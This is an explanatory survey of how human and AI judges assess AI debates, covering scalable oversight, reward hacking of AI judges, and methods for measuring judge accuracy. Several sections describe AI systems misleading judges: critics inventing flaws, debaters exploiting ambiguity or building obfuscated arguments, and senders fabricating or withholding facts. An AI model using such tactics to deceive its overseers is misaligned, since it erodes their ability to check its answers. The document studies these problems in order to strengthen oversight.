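# Judging AI arguments without knowing the answer: human judges, AI judges and how each is misled

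## What a judge of AI arguments does and how its accuracy is measured

A judge of AI arguments is a person or an AI model that reads what AI systems argue about a question and decides which answer is correct. The judge usually knows less than those systems and never sees the ground truth (the correct answer), though an experimenter may know it. Developers use judges' verdicts to train and grade AI systems, including on work that people struggle to check themselves.

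*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical dispute. An AI system called Alice was given a competition-style problem about three positive numbers x, y and z that satisfy (x/y + y/z + z/x) + (y/x + z/y + x/z) = 8. It had to find the smallest possible product of the two bracketed sums. Alice treated the ratios as the roots of a cubic equation, derived a condition on those roots, and got (11√105 − 81)/2, about 15.86. A second system, Bob, had 100 words to reply, and objected that at Alice's value the cubic has only one real root, so no x, y and z can produce it. Bob was right, because the condition Alice checked is necessary for three real roots but not sufficient. The true minimum is 22√11 − 57, about 15.97.

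The judge, a third and smaller model, read the problem, Alice's solution and Bob's objection, and ruled against Alice. On its own it solves about 66% of problems like this one, so about a third of the time it has to judge a solution it could not have produced.

### Where the verdicts go

In that experiment, the judge's verdict was a training signal. The judge voted eight times on each exchange, and Alice and Bob were each rewarded with their share of the votes, so six votes for Alice gave Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Repeated voting averages out the judge's random errors, but not systematic errors, which the judge makes every time in the same circumstances and so repeats in all eight votes.

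In this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a reward scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from people's judgments, often through a second model trained to predict those judgments, because people can't rate every answer in a long training run. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge supplies the scores. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes problems with both. Human labels are expensive, and developers typically collect them ahead of time, so they fit the model less well as it changes. AI labels vary in quality, and a model can learn to exploit them during training, which is a form of reward hacking. Where a program can check the answer, developers can use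 it instead of a judge. Judges are needed for other tasks, and Kenton and colleagues (2026) give summaries of long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values as examples.

Judges also grade finished systems. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) examines AI judges that mark 4,530 machine-written answers about perovskite solar cells, to report how accurate each answering system is and rank the systems. A judge's mistake could lead someone to pick the wrong system from the ranking, though no model learns from it.

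The judge may instead be a person with a decision to make. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, imagine an employer who has a candidate's résumé and links to past work and asks two AI systems whether to offer an interview. An AI system can also point out flaws in a document or a piece of code without a full debate. Elasky and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that such critiques help human reviewers, though the AI critics sometimes invent flaws.

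### Debate, consultancy and critics

Irving and colleagues introduced debate as a game with a human judge. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. The theoretical argument for debate rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a limited judge could supervise much stronger agents.

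Later experiments keep the same basic setup but vary the details. Debaters may speak simultaneously or in turn, and they may defend a side the experimenter assigns or one they chose. In the dispute above, only Alice proposed an answer. Bob was a critic, a debater who assesses or attacks an answer another system has proposed. Experiments differ in how free the critic is to agree. In one version, Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but Bob's reward was always one minus Alice's, so Bob never gained by agreeing. Elasky and colleagues use a critic that can endorse the proposer's answer, and both can then win.

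Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge, who in many versions may ask questions, decides whether to accept it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, run each question twice, with the consultant arguing once for the correct answer and once for the wrong one. They intend this as a worst-case stand-in for RLHF, where the feedback cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. As they acknowledge, it is also an easy baseline for debate to beat, because half the time the judge hears only an argument for the wrong answer. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it would itself give, which is closer to how an AI system ordinarily behaves. Elasky and colleagues chose this version as their baseline so that consultancy's results would not suffer from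 forcing the consultant to argue for wrong answers. A claim that debate beats consultancy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version of consultancy was used.

### Two ways for a judge to know less

Experimenters need a judge that is worse informed or less able than the debaters, and they have built the difference in two ways.

In some experiments, the debaters can see evidence that the judge cannot. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the question is about a text that only the debaters may read. Kenton and colleagues (2024) include tasks of this type and add a tool that checks whether a debater's quotes appear in the text. This prevents debaters from making up quotes, though they can still lie about what a passage means.

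The other is a capability gap, where everyone sees the same material but the debaters are better at the task. Alice's cubic is an example. In one pairing that Elasky and colleagues test on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, the debater solves 62.5% of the puzzles alone and the judge 12.5%. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also let the judge see all the text. They pair a strong debating model with weaker models, or with people who are not experts in the subject, and take general benchmark rankings as evidence that the debater is more capable.

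This distinction affects how far a result generalizes. With an information gap, a debater can help the judge just by finding the right paragraph, and a verified quotation often nearly settles the question. With a capability gap, the judge already has all the information and must follow the reasoning. Future AI systems will presumably exceed their supervisors in reasoning and skill as well as in reading, so success with hidden texts is weaker evidence about supervising them than success across a capability gap. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which used hidden texts, acknowledges that access to information is only one way in which models may become stronger than the people overseeing them.

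### Testing a judge against answers it cannot see

To measure a judge's accuracy, experimenters choose questions whose answers they know, withhold those answers from the judge, and compare its verdicts with the correct answers. Each question also needs a plausible wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues (2024) keep the correct option and one randomly chosen wrong option from each multiple-choice question. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) uses 100 school mathematics problems with generated wrong answers. For coding tasks, the proposer can write any program, and experimenters use hidden tests to check whether it works.

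When the experiment involves training, the answer key also has to stay out of the training. Kenton and colleagues (2026) train Alice and Bob on the judge's votes alone and use the known answers only to measure the judge's accuracy. This imitates the situation of interest, in which no answer key exists.

A judge's score after hearing the arguments is hard to interpret unless we know how the judge would have scored without them. If 60 of 100 judges choose the right answer after a debate, but 60 would have chosen it anyway, the debate produced no net gain in accuracy. The question may have been in an AI judge's training data, and people may already know the answer. One remedy is to also ask judges the question without the arguments. Kenton and colleagues (2024) do this, and for questions about an article they test the judge both without the article and with it, so that debate can be compared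 with no access to the article and with full access.

Carro and colleagues instead record each judge's choice and confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after the debate. They also arrange for about half the judges to start with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for instance, is likely to accept a false claim about American policy on them in the 1970s. This design shows how many judges move toward the truth and how many move away from it, which anyone planning to rely on the procedure would want to know. A rise from 50 correct judges to 60 could mean that ten dropped a mistake, or that thirty did while twenty others switched from the right answer to the wrong one.

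The answer key itself can be wrong. Elasky and colleagues had AI reviewers check BigCodeBench, a widely used collection of 1,140 programming tasks, and the reviewers flagged problems in 646 of them. One task asks for a series of dates that includes both the start and the end. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote code that returned ten and the judge accepted it, but the code failed the test, so the judge's sensible verdict was counted as an error. A similar problem arises in mathematics when only the final answer is checked, because a judge who rejects a solution for a real flaw in its reasoning is marked wrong if the final answer happens to be right.

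### Counting right and wrong verdicts

A verdict on a proposed answer can come out in four ways. Take 100 answers, 80 of them correct, and a judge with these results:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 70 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) |
| Answer is wrong | 5 false positives (FP) | 15 true negatives (TN) |

A judge makes a false positive when it accepts a wrong answer, as it would have done had it believed Alice, and a false negative when it rejects a correct one. This judge is right 85 times out of 100, but a judge that accepted every answer without reading it would be right 80 times. Plain accuracy hardly separates the two because most of the answers were correct.

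The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) separates them well. It uses all four counts:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FN)(FP+TN)(TP+FP)(FN+TN)}}$$

The MCC runs from −1, where every verdict is wrong, to +1, where every verdict is right, and 0 means the verdicts have no relation to the truth. For the judge in the table, the numerator is 70 × 15 − 5 × 10 = 1,000 and the denominator is √(80 × 20 × 75 × 25), about 1,732, so the MCC is about 0.58. For the judge who accepts everything, both are zero, and the MCC is 0 by convention.

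Macro-F1 is the other measure that recurs in this literature. For each class of answer, correct and wrong, one computes an F1 score, which balances how many of that class the judge found against how often it was right when it named that class. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two. For correct answers the formula is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), here 140/155 or 0.90. For wrong answers TN takes the place of TP, giving 30/45 or 0.67, and the average is 0.78. The judge who accepts everything gets 0.89 on correct answers and 0 on wrong ones. A third judge, who accepts 80% of answers at random, completes the comparison:

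| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80% | 0.44 | 0 |
| Accepts 80% at random | 68% | 0.50 | 0 |
| The judge in the first table | 85% | 0.78 | 0.58 |

Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1 because consultancy tends to make judges agree with whoever is speaking, a habit that would raise their accuracy whenever most proposals are correct. Kenton and colleagues (2026) prefer MCC, partly because it falls whether the judge becomes too lenient or too harsh. All yes-or-no classifiers share this problem. *VendorBench-100* (2026), a test of deepfake detectors, ranks by MCC because a detector that called every image fake would score 79% on its collection. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for a simpler measure, the average of the judge's success rates on correct and on wrong answers. This average is 81% for the judge in the first table and 50% for the one who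 accepts everything.

Papers divide false positives by different totals, so their percentages need checking. The judge above accepted 5 of the 20 wrong answers, a false positive rate of 25%, but those 5 are 5% of all its verdicts. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* divides by the number of wrong answers, while Elasky and colleagues divide by all verdicts in their error tables.

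The rate among wrong answers is more useful to anyone working without an answer key. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a judge's true and false positive rates on a small set of labeled answers, then uses them to convert a threshold for the true failure rate into the matching threshold for the failure rate the judge reports. The same arithmetic applies to acceptances. The judge above accepts 87.5% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones. If it accepts 60% of a new batch, the share of correct answers is about (60 − 25) / (87.5 − 25), or 56%. This correction holds only while the judge's error rates stay the same on the new batch, and training a model to win the judge's approval will change them.

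### Why false positives cost more in training

A false negative withholds reward from a good answer. That wastes effort, but the model can still learn from other good answers to similar questions that do earn reward. A false positive rewards the model for a bad answer and, as Elasky and colleagues put it, teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. Training then makes similar answers more common, so the judge sees more of the errors it fails to catch. False negatives don't tend to multiply in this way, though a judge who always rejects one sound method will still drive the model away from it.

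When questions are harder, a larger share of the rewards goes to wrong answers, even if the judge stays just as good. If the same judge sees 200 answers of which only 40 are correct, at its usual rates it accepts 35 of the correct answers and 40 of the 160 wrong ones, so more than half of its rewards go to wrong answers. Yet its accuracy falls only from 85% to 77.5%, and its MCC from 0.58 to 0.52.

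## How a judge can weigh claims it cannot check

A judge that can't work out the right answer can still ask whether what it hears would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. Philosophers have studied a version of this problem since Plato, whose Socrates wondered how someone without medical knowledge could tell a real doctor from a pretender. In the modern version, which Goldman (2001) calls the novice/2-expert problem in *Experts*, two apparent experts contradict each other, and a novice must decide which to believe without any opinion of their own on the subject that they trust. A juror hearing rival expert witnesses is in this position, and so is a judge hearing Alice and Bob argue about a cubic equation it might not have solved.

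### What a novice can go on

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help a layperson choose between two experts: the experts' own arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' assessments of the two (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

An expert's argument seldom gives a novice direct justification for its conclusion, which would require the novice to see firsthand that the premises are true and that they support the conclusion. Many of an expert's statements are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. The novice also can't easily tell how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, since the two experts will disagree about that too.

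A debate between two experts can still give a novice indirect justification for believing one of them. If one expert answers every point the other raises, while her own points go unanswered, the best explanation may be that she knows more about the subject and so is more likely to be right. Goldman treats this as a real but inconclusive sign. Skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are, and distinguishing a rebuttal from something that merely sounds like one requires some of the expertise the novice lacks.

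Evidence about the speakers, such as their interests, avoids some of these difficulties. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader can use that evidence without understanding oncology.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. Novices can use it even if they couldn't judge the expert's answers when they were given, because they can sometimes check those answers later. Today only someone with astronomical knowledge can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in Santa Fe that day will know. Novices can therefore recognize expertise in someone who keeps making such predictions correctly, or in a mechanic whose repairs work.

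### When both speakers are copies of one model

In many debate experiments, the two debaters are copies of one AI model, instructed to defend opposite answers. Most of the evidence about the speakers then can't help the judge choose between them, because both copies have the same credentials, such as training and benchmark scores, and the same track record. If the model gets 80% of such questions right, the judge knows how far to trust the answer it would give by itself, but not which copy is defending the right answer.

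A judge also can't use the copies' interests to choose between them when each gains only by winning, but it can if the experimenter changes the rewards. For example, a critic that can endorse an answer and still win, like the one Elasky and colleagues used, has less reason than Bob to attack a correct answer, so its objections should count for more.

Asking more copies of the same AI for their opinion adds little. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone. A second opinion counts as evidence only if the second person is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A follower who agrees with the guru 80% of the time, whether the guru is right or wrong, adds nothing despite sometimes dissenting.

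In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that this principle does not hold in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle might fail among people because followers may have chosen their leader carefully, in which case the size of the following is some evidence that the leader is worth following. Copies of a model have made no such choice, and their agreement helps to rule out a random error but not a systematic one.

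Agreement between different models is better evidence than agreement between copies of one model, but different models' errors are still far from independent. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors are more strongly correlated between models that share a developer or base architecture, and also between more accurate models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly a thousand items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), Gorbett, Shaham and Jana had pairs of models assess the same claims. Up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, even after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes.

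The arguments themselves may carry some information even when the debaters are copies of the same model, since one copy has to defend an answer the model would not itself give. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that debaters are less persuasive in that position. This helps the judge when the model's own answer is correct, but it makes the wrong side more persuasive when the model is mistaken.

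When two opponents have the same track record, it doesn't help the judge choose between them. But the judge can still consider how often similar objections from similar critics have turned out to be right.

### How far an argument should move the judge

Bayes' rule shows how to use such a record. It is easiest to apply to odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A belief of 60% corresponds to odds of 60/40, or 1.5. If E is whatever the judge has just heard, then

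$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid E)}{P(\text{false}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{true})}{P(E\mid\text{false})}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how often the judge would hear E if the claim were true with how often the judge would hear E if it were false. A ratio of 1 leaves the judge's belief unchanged. Goldman's proof about followers uses the same rule, since a follower who agrees equally often whether the claim is true or false contributes a ratio of 1.

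In an invented example, a judge starts out 50% confident that a claim is true, which is odds of 1. An AI system can find a good argument for 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones. Hearing a good argument multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so the judge's confidence rises to 60%. The rise is small because good arguments for false claims are common. The argument is evidence as long as true claims are easier to argue for than false ones, even if the system had instructions to argue for the claim whatever its merits.

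Now a critic examines the claims that come with good arguments. It convinces the judge of a flaw in 5% of the true ones and 70% of the false ones. If the critic fails to convince the judge, the judge multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, and belief rises from 60% to about 83%. If the critic succeeds, the judge multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.70, or about 0.07, and belief falls to about 10%. A judge who accepts only the claims that survive criticism will be right 85% of the time, compared with 60% for one who accepts every well-argued claim.

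Suppose the critic then becomes more persuasive and can invent a convincing flaw in half of all true claims, while its success against false ones stays at 70%. The judge's belief that a claim is true is now about 71% if the critic presents no flaw and about 52% if it presents one. An objection is now much weaker evidence that a claim is false, since it used to lower the judge's belief from 60% to 10%.

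Both figures are above 50%, so the judge does best to accept the claim whatever the critic says. It will then be right 60% of the time, the same as with no critic. A judge that doesn't notice the change and keeps rejecting every claim the critic attacks will be right only 58% of the time.

The judge can't tell a convincing invented flaw from a convincing real one by the objection alone. It needs to know how often the critic succeeds with each kind, and someone has to estimate those rates on questions with known answers. The estimates go out of date if the critic becomes better at persuading.

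### When competing advocates bring out the truth

The polished critic was harmful because it could make up flaws. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) study a decision-maker who must learn the facts from parties with a stake in the decision. Unlike the critic, these parties can't pass off false claims, because the information is verifiable, but they can withhold facts.

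A sophisticated, well-informed decision-maker may need to hear from only one interested party. For example, a used-car buyer may know that every car has an inspection report and that every seller wants a high price. The owner of an excellent car will show the report. The buyer can then infer that a car without one is less than excellent, which gives the owner of a good car a reason to show the report too, and then the owner of a fair one. Eventually everyone except the owners of the worst cars has a reason to show the report. Economists call this unraveling. It depends on the buyer knowing what information to expect and being suspicious when it is missing. A naive buyer, who believes the seller and infers nothing from omissions, can end up with a bad car even if everything the seller says is true.

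Competition can protect a naive buyer, but Milgrom and Roberts find that it isn't generally enough. Two dealers selling the same model may both keep quiet about its weak gearbox, while a rival who profits if the sale falls through will mention it. If the parties' interests conflict enough, competition can reduce or even remove the decision-maker's need for background knowledge and strategic sophistication. The key condition, according to the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica, is that some party must want the facts known, whatever they are.

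A debate over two answers, one of them right, appears to meet this condition when the debaters' rewards are opposed, because the debater with the right answer always gains if the judge learns the truth. But if both answers are wrong, each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, not by giving the correct answer. The result also assumes that at least one debater knows the decisive fact. If the debaters are copies of the same model, both may have missed it, and a debater who does know it may be unable to explain it to the judge within the word limit.

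Verifiability is essential too. If the debaters can say anything, each will insist that the facts are on its side. A naive judge then hears the same two speeches whichever side is right, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Opposed interests give the debater with the right answer a motive to prove it, but that debater also needs something to say that its opponent can't imitate.

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested how the ability to check claims affects communication between two AI models. A sender model knew 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and wrote a message meant partly to inform and partly to impress. A receiver model read the message, could pay to check some of the facts, and then estimated all of them. In the ordinary version of the game, half the facts could be checked.

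The researchers then varied what the receiver could verify, using one pair of models, Grok 4.1 Fast as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver. When the receiver could verify nothing and claims carried no penalty for the sender, fabrication and exaggeration rose sharply. When it could see the true value of everything the sender mentioned, fabrication largely stopped, and the sender left out unfavourable facts instead. The receiver's estimates were most accurate with full verification and least accurate with none. Without verification, the receiver also disbelieved more true statements, so honest senders would be worse off too. The experiment covers only one pair of models, but the results fit the theory, including the omissions, because there was no rival to supply what the sender left out.

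True statements can be nearly worthless as evidence when an arguer chooses which ones to make. Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) describes a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer may make only true statements, and points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there are ten such signs, each appearing independently on 60% of the boxes with diamonds and 40% of the empty ones. A buyer who checks for the blue stamp and finds it should multiply the odds of a diamond by 1.5. But an arguer who searches for any favourable sign and mentions one has shown only that the box has at least one of the ten, which is true of more than 99% of boxes of either kind, so the buyer's odds should hardly change. An opponent can counter this selection by listing the signs the box lacks.

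### What a judge can check and what it must take on trust

Testimony here is a statement the judge can accept only on the speaker's word, while checkable evidence is something the judge can confirm for itself, whoever presents it. A single objection can contain both. When Bob objected that Alice's condition was necessary but not sufficient, a judge unfamiliar with cubic equations had to take that on trust, but could also put Alice's value into the cubic and count the real roots.

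How much a successful check proves depends on what the judge checked. If a quotation matches the source, the judge is still trusting the debater that nothing elsewhere in the text changes its meaning. If one step of arithmetic is right, the argument may still fail at another. But one genuine counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, however many other cases agree with it.

Elasky and colleagues note that debate's gains over consultancy were smaller in areas such as mathematics, coding and logic than in hidden-text experiments. One would expect this if much of the gain in hidden-text experiments came from quotations the judge could check.

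In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) say that passing a check should count in a claim's favour only if a false claim would have a known chance of failing, however the AI system responds. In their example, an AI system draws up a conference schedule and states that the schedule has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement, picks one at random and compares it with the records. With 200 requirements and one conflict, each random pick has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the conflict, so each pass is weak evidence. Asking the system to explain an entry may help the organizer decide where to look next, but Zhang and colleagues do not count the explanation itself as evidence.

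A single conflict is enough to show that a schedule fails. For example, Lee might be down for a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. A critic who has found this conflict can save the judge a long search, and the judge can confirm it by comparing two lines, without having to trust the critic. If the critic reports no conflict, that counts in the schedule's favour only to the extent that the judge has reason to think the critic would have found one if it existed.

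Stronger checks need fewer repetitions. A standard randomized test for the product of two matrices passes a wrong product at most half the time. Under the rule that Zhang and colleagues propose, a judge who wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a wrong product needs five passes in a row, which a wrong product has at most a 1 in 32 chance of getting. If the judge can make mistakes and is sure only of carrying out each check correctly 90% of the time, a wrong product can pass each check up to 55% of the time, so the judge needs six passes. Mistakes can also make a correct product fail, and the extra check adds another chance of this. In the worst case, a correct product passes all six checks only 53% of the time.

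A judge can also check for contradictions without knowing the answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately about pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, even if the judge can't tell which. A debater can try to draw out such contradictions by cross-examining its opponent. This check misses a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers don't contradict each other. Gorbett and colleagues point out that a model trained to avoid contradicting itself would make nearly all its errors this way.

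Some claims will always rest on testimony, so the judge needs a reason to rely on the speaker. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026), drawing on the philosopher Edward Craig, argues that a trustworthy informant needs both competence and a detectable sign of when to rely on it. Fluent, confident prose is a poor sign, because a model can produce it whether its answer is right or wrong. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing trust in AI systems as sources of knowledge on demonstrable competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behaviour. Falsifiability is probably the most useful of these within a single debate, since a judge can hardly establish competence or good conduct from one exchange.

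A judge could also refuse to count any objection it can't check. Suppose that, in the invented example, the critic can then convince the judge of a flaw in only 1% of true claims and 40% of false ones. The 1% comes from the judge's own mistakes, and the 40% is no higher because many real flaws are hard to demonstrate briefly. An objection that passes the check lowers the judge's belief in the claim from 60% to about 4%. If the critic shows no flaw, belief rises to about 71%, less than the 83% of the original example, because the critic now exposes fewer false claims. The judge is right about 75% of the time, which is worse than the 85% it reached by trusting the original critic but much better than the 60% it could manage with the critic that had learned to invent flaws.

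## The view that the rules of debate can make up for a weak judge

A judge that ignores every objection it can't check will reject many sound ones. Irving and colleagues propose that the debaters keep arguing about such an objection until the part still in dispute is small enough for the judge to check. On this view, a judge can be much weaker than the debaters because the rules narrow what it has to decide.

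### Narrowing a dispute to one small claim

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the everyday example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one debater can't say anything more that would change the judge's mind. Neither lists everything relevant to the choice, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. Each reply has to answer the point just made. If Alice switches to Hawaii partway through, she loses, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska.

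All the possible points and counterpoints form a branching tree too large to show anyone. A debate follows a single path through it, which is informative if both debaters are strong, because each has picked the best reply it could find at every step. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur can't evaluate the moves of two professionals but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player.

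Lying is supposed to be harder than refuting a lie because an argument for a false conclusion must go wrong somewhere, and the opponent needs to expose only one flaw. The liar has to defend whichever step the opponent attacks. Defending a false step usually takes another false claim, which must also fit everything else the judge knows. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie when they played an informal version in which two people argued about whether a photo the judge couldn't see showed a cat or a dog. An honest player might say that a small rectangle marks the cat's green eye. If the liar answers that it is a blade of grass, the honest player can reply that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each player could reveal one pixel, so the argument could end in a fact that neither could fake.

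Another of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are 18. The judge can add and can test whether a small number is prime, but doesn't count the primes itself. In each round, Alice splits the disputed range in half and states how many primes each half contains, and Bob challenges one half.

| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Alice's split | Bob challenges |
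|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 11 in 1–32, 8 in 33–64 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 4 in 33–48, 4 in 49–64 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 1 in 49–56, 3 in 57–64 | 57–64 |
| 57–64 | 3 | 2 in 57–60, 1 in 61–64 | 57–60 |
| 57–60 | 2 | 1 in 57–58, 1 in 59–60 | 57–58 |
| 57–58 | 1 | 57 is prime, 58 is not | 57 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up to the total before it, then that 57 is 3 × 19 and so isn't prime, which means Alice loses. Alice could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere in the range, but when two counts add up to a false total, at least one of them is wrong, so Bob always has something to challenge. Doubling the range adds only one round, and a range of a million numbers takes about 20 rounds.

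The last claim may even contain words the judge doesn't understand. Someone who knows no category theory can still see that a "free functor" must be unique if they are told that it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are both unique. Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy, and leave it to experiments to determine whether people can judge such steps reliably.

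"AI safety via debate" includes an experiment that shows how much a rule can matter. The judge was a small image classifier that identified handwritten digits from four pixels, and with random pixels it was right 48.2% of the time. Two debaters who could see the whole image then took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. When the dishonest debater could change its digit during the game, the honest debater won 59.7% of games. When the dishonest debater had to name its digit at the start, that rose to 85.2%, with the same judge and number of pixels. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about what was in them, which makes this an easier case than an argument in words.

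### What the comparison with complexity theory shows

To make the argument precise, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a computer program, H, that runs in polynomial time: its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The questions that such a program can answer alone form the class P. If an AI system can propose a solution x for H to check, the program can handle the larger class NP. Now add an opponent who can reply with an objection y. Alice wins on question q if

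$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

that is, if Alice has some opening statement x that H accepts whatever Bob replies. Further rounds add further pairs of moves. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns is one example.

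"AI Safety via Debate" proves that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play gives the right answer. In principle, then, the judge needs to do only a small amount of work, even when the problem is far too large for it to solve alone.

The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. It also assumes a judge that is chosen to suit the problem and never makes a mistake. Nobody can choose a human judge that way, and the theorem doesn't imply that training would find perfect play. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies only. They think that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit debate, and that whether people are above that threshold is an empirical question.

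### Ambiguity and cross-examination

In 2019 a team at OpenAI tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes debates about short physics puzzles, in which one knowledgeable debater defended the right answer and another defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. In free-form debates, even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour didn't reliably find it. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them or kept returning to the most appealing part of their case.

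The team responded by making the debaters narrow the dispute. Each round took up one claim from the round before, and the judge decided the debate on the last one. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, one argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement does increase if "the iceberg" means only the ice, but that doesn't make the water spill over. An increase would make it spill over if "the iceberg" included the air, but then there is no increase. The debater could switch to whichever meaning suited the part under attack. An honest opponent struggled to explain the trick within the limit of 250 characters, and the judge couldn't simply punish vagueness, because honest debaters also had to be vague at that length.

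The team addressed this problem with cross-examination. A debater can put a question to copies of its opponent from earlier in the debate, which don't know what has happened since. The honest debater asks whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the copies consistently give one answer, the honest debater attacks the part of the argument that this answer makes false. If their answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. AI systems are easy to copy this way. For human debaters, the team suggested putting the question to a teammate who hadn't seen the later exchanges.

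In theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Barnes and colleagues also found it promising in several practical examples, though they thought a sufficiently evasive debater might still defeat it.

Ambiguity later turned up in debates between AI systems. Kenton and colleagues (2024) examined 12 mistakes by their strongest AI judge on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had chosen a convenient reading. Cross-examining the debater would help less in these cases because the reading may be consistent and even reasonable, so someone has to write a better question.

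### Arguments with an error nobody can find

Cross-examination can make a debater commit to an argument, but the opponent still has to find what is wrong with it. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters could often build arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They called these "obfuscated arguments" and had no fix for them at the time.

A standard example again involves primes. Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob can run a fast test showing that the number isn't prime, so he knows that at least one of the ten claims is false. But he can't tell which, because no known method finds the factors of such numbers efficiently. Alice may not know either. If Bob guesses, Alice divides the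 range he chose into ten again, and after three rounds he may have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having chosen a range that contains a factor.

In the earlier debate about 57, Bob always knew which half to challenge. The 2018 theorem ensures this by assuming that Bob has unlimited computing power, which real debaters don't have. Changing who gets the benefit of the doubt won't solve the problem. If the judge accepts any argument in which Bob can't show a flaw, Alice can win with obfuscation. If the judge instead rejects an argument whenever Bob insists it has a flaw somewhere, Bob can defeat any long argument, including a correct one.

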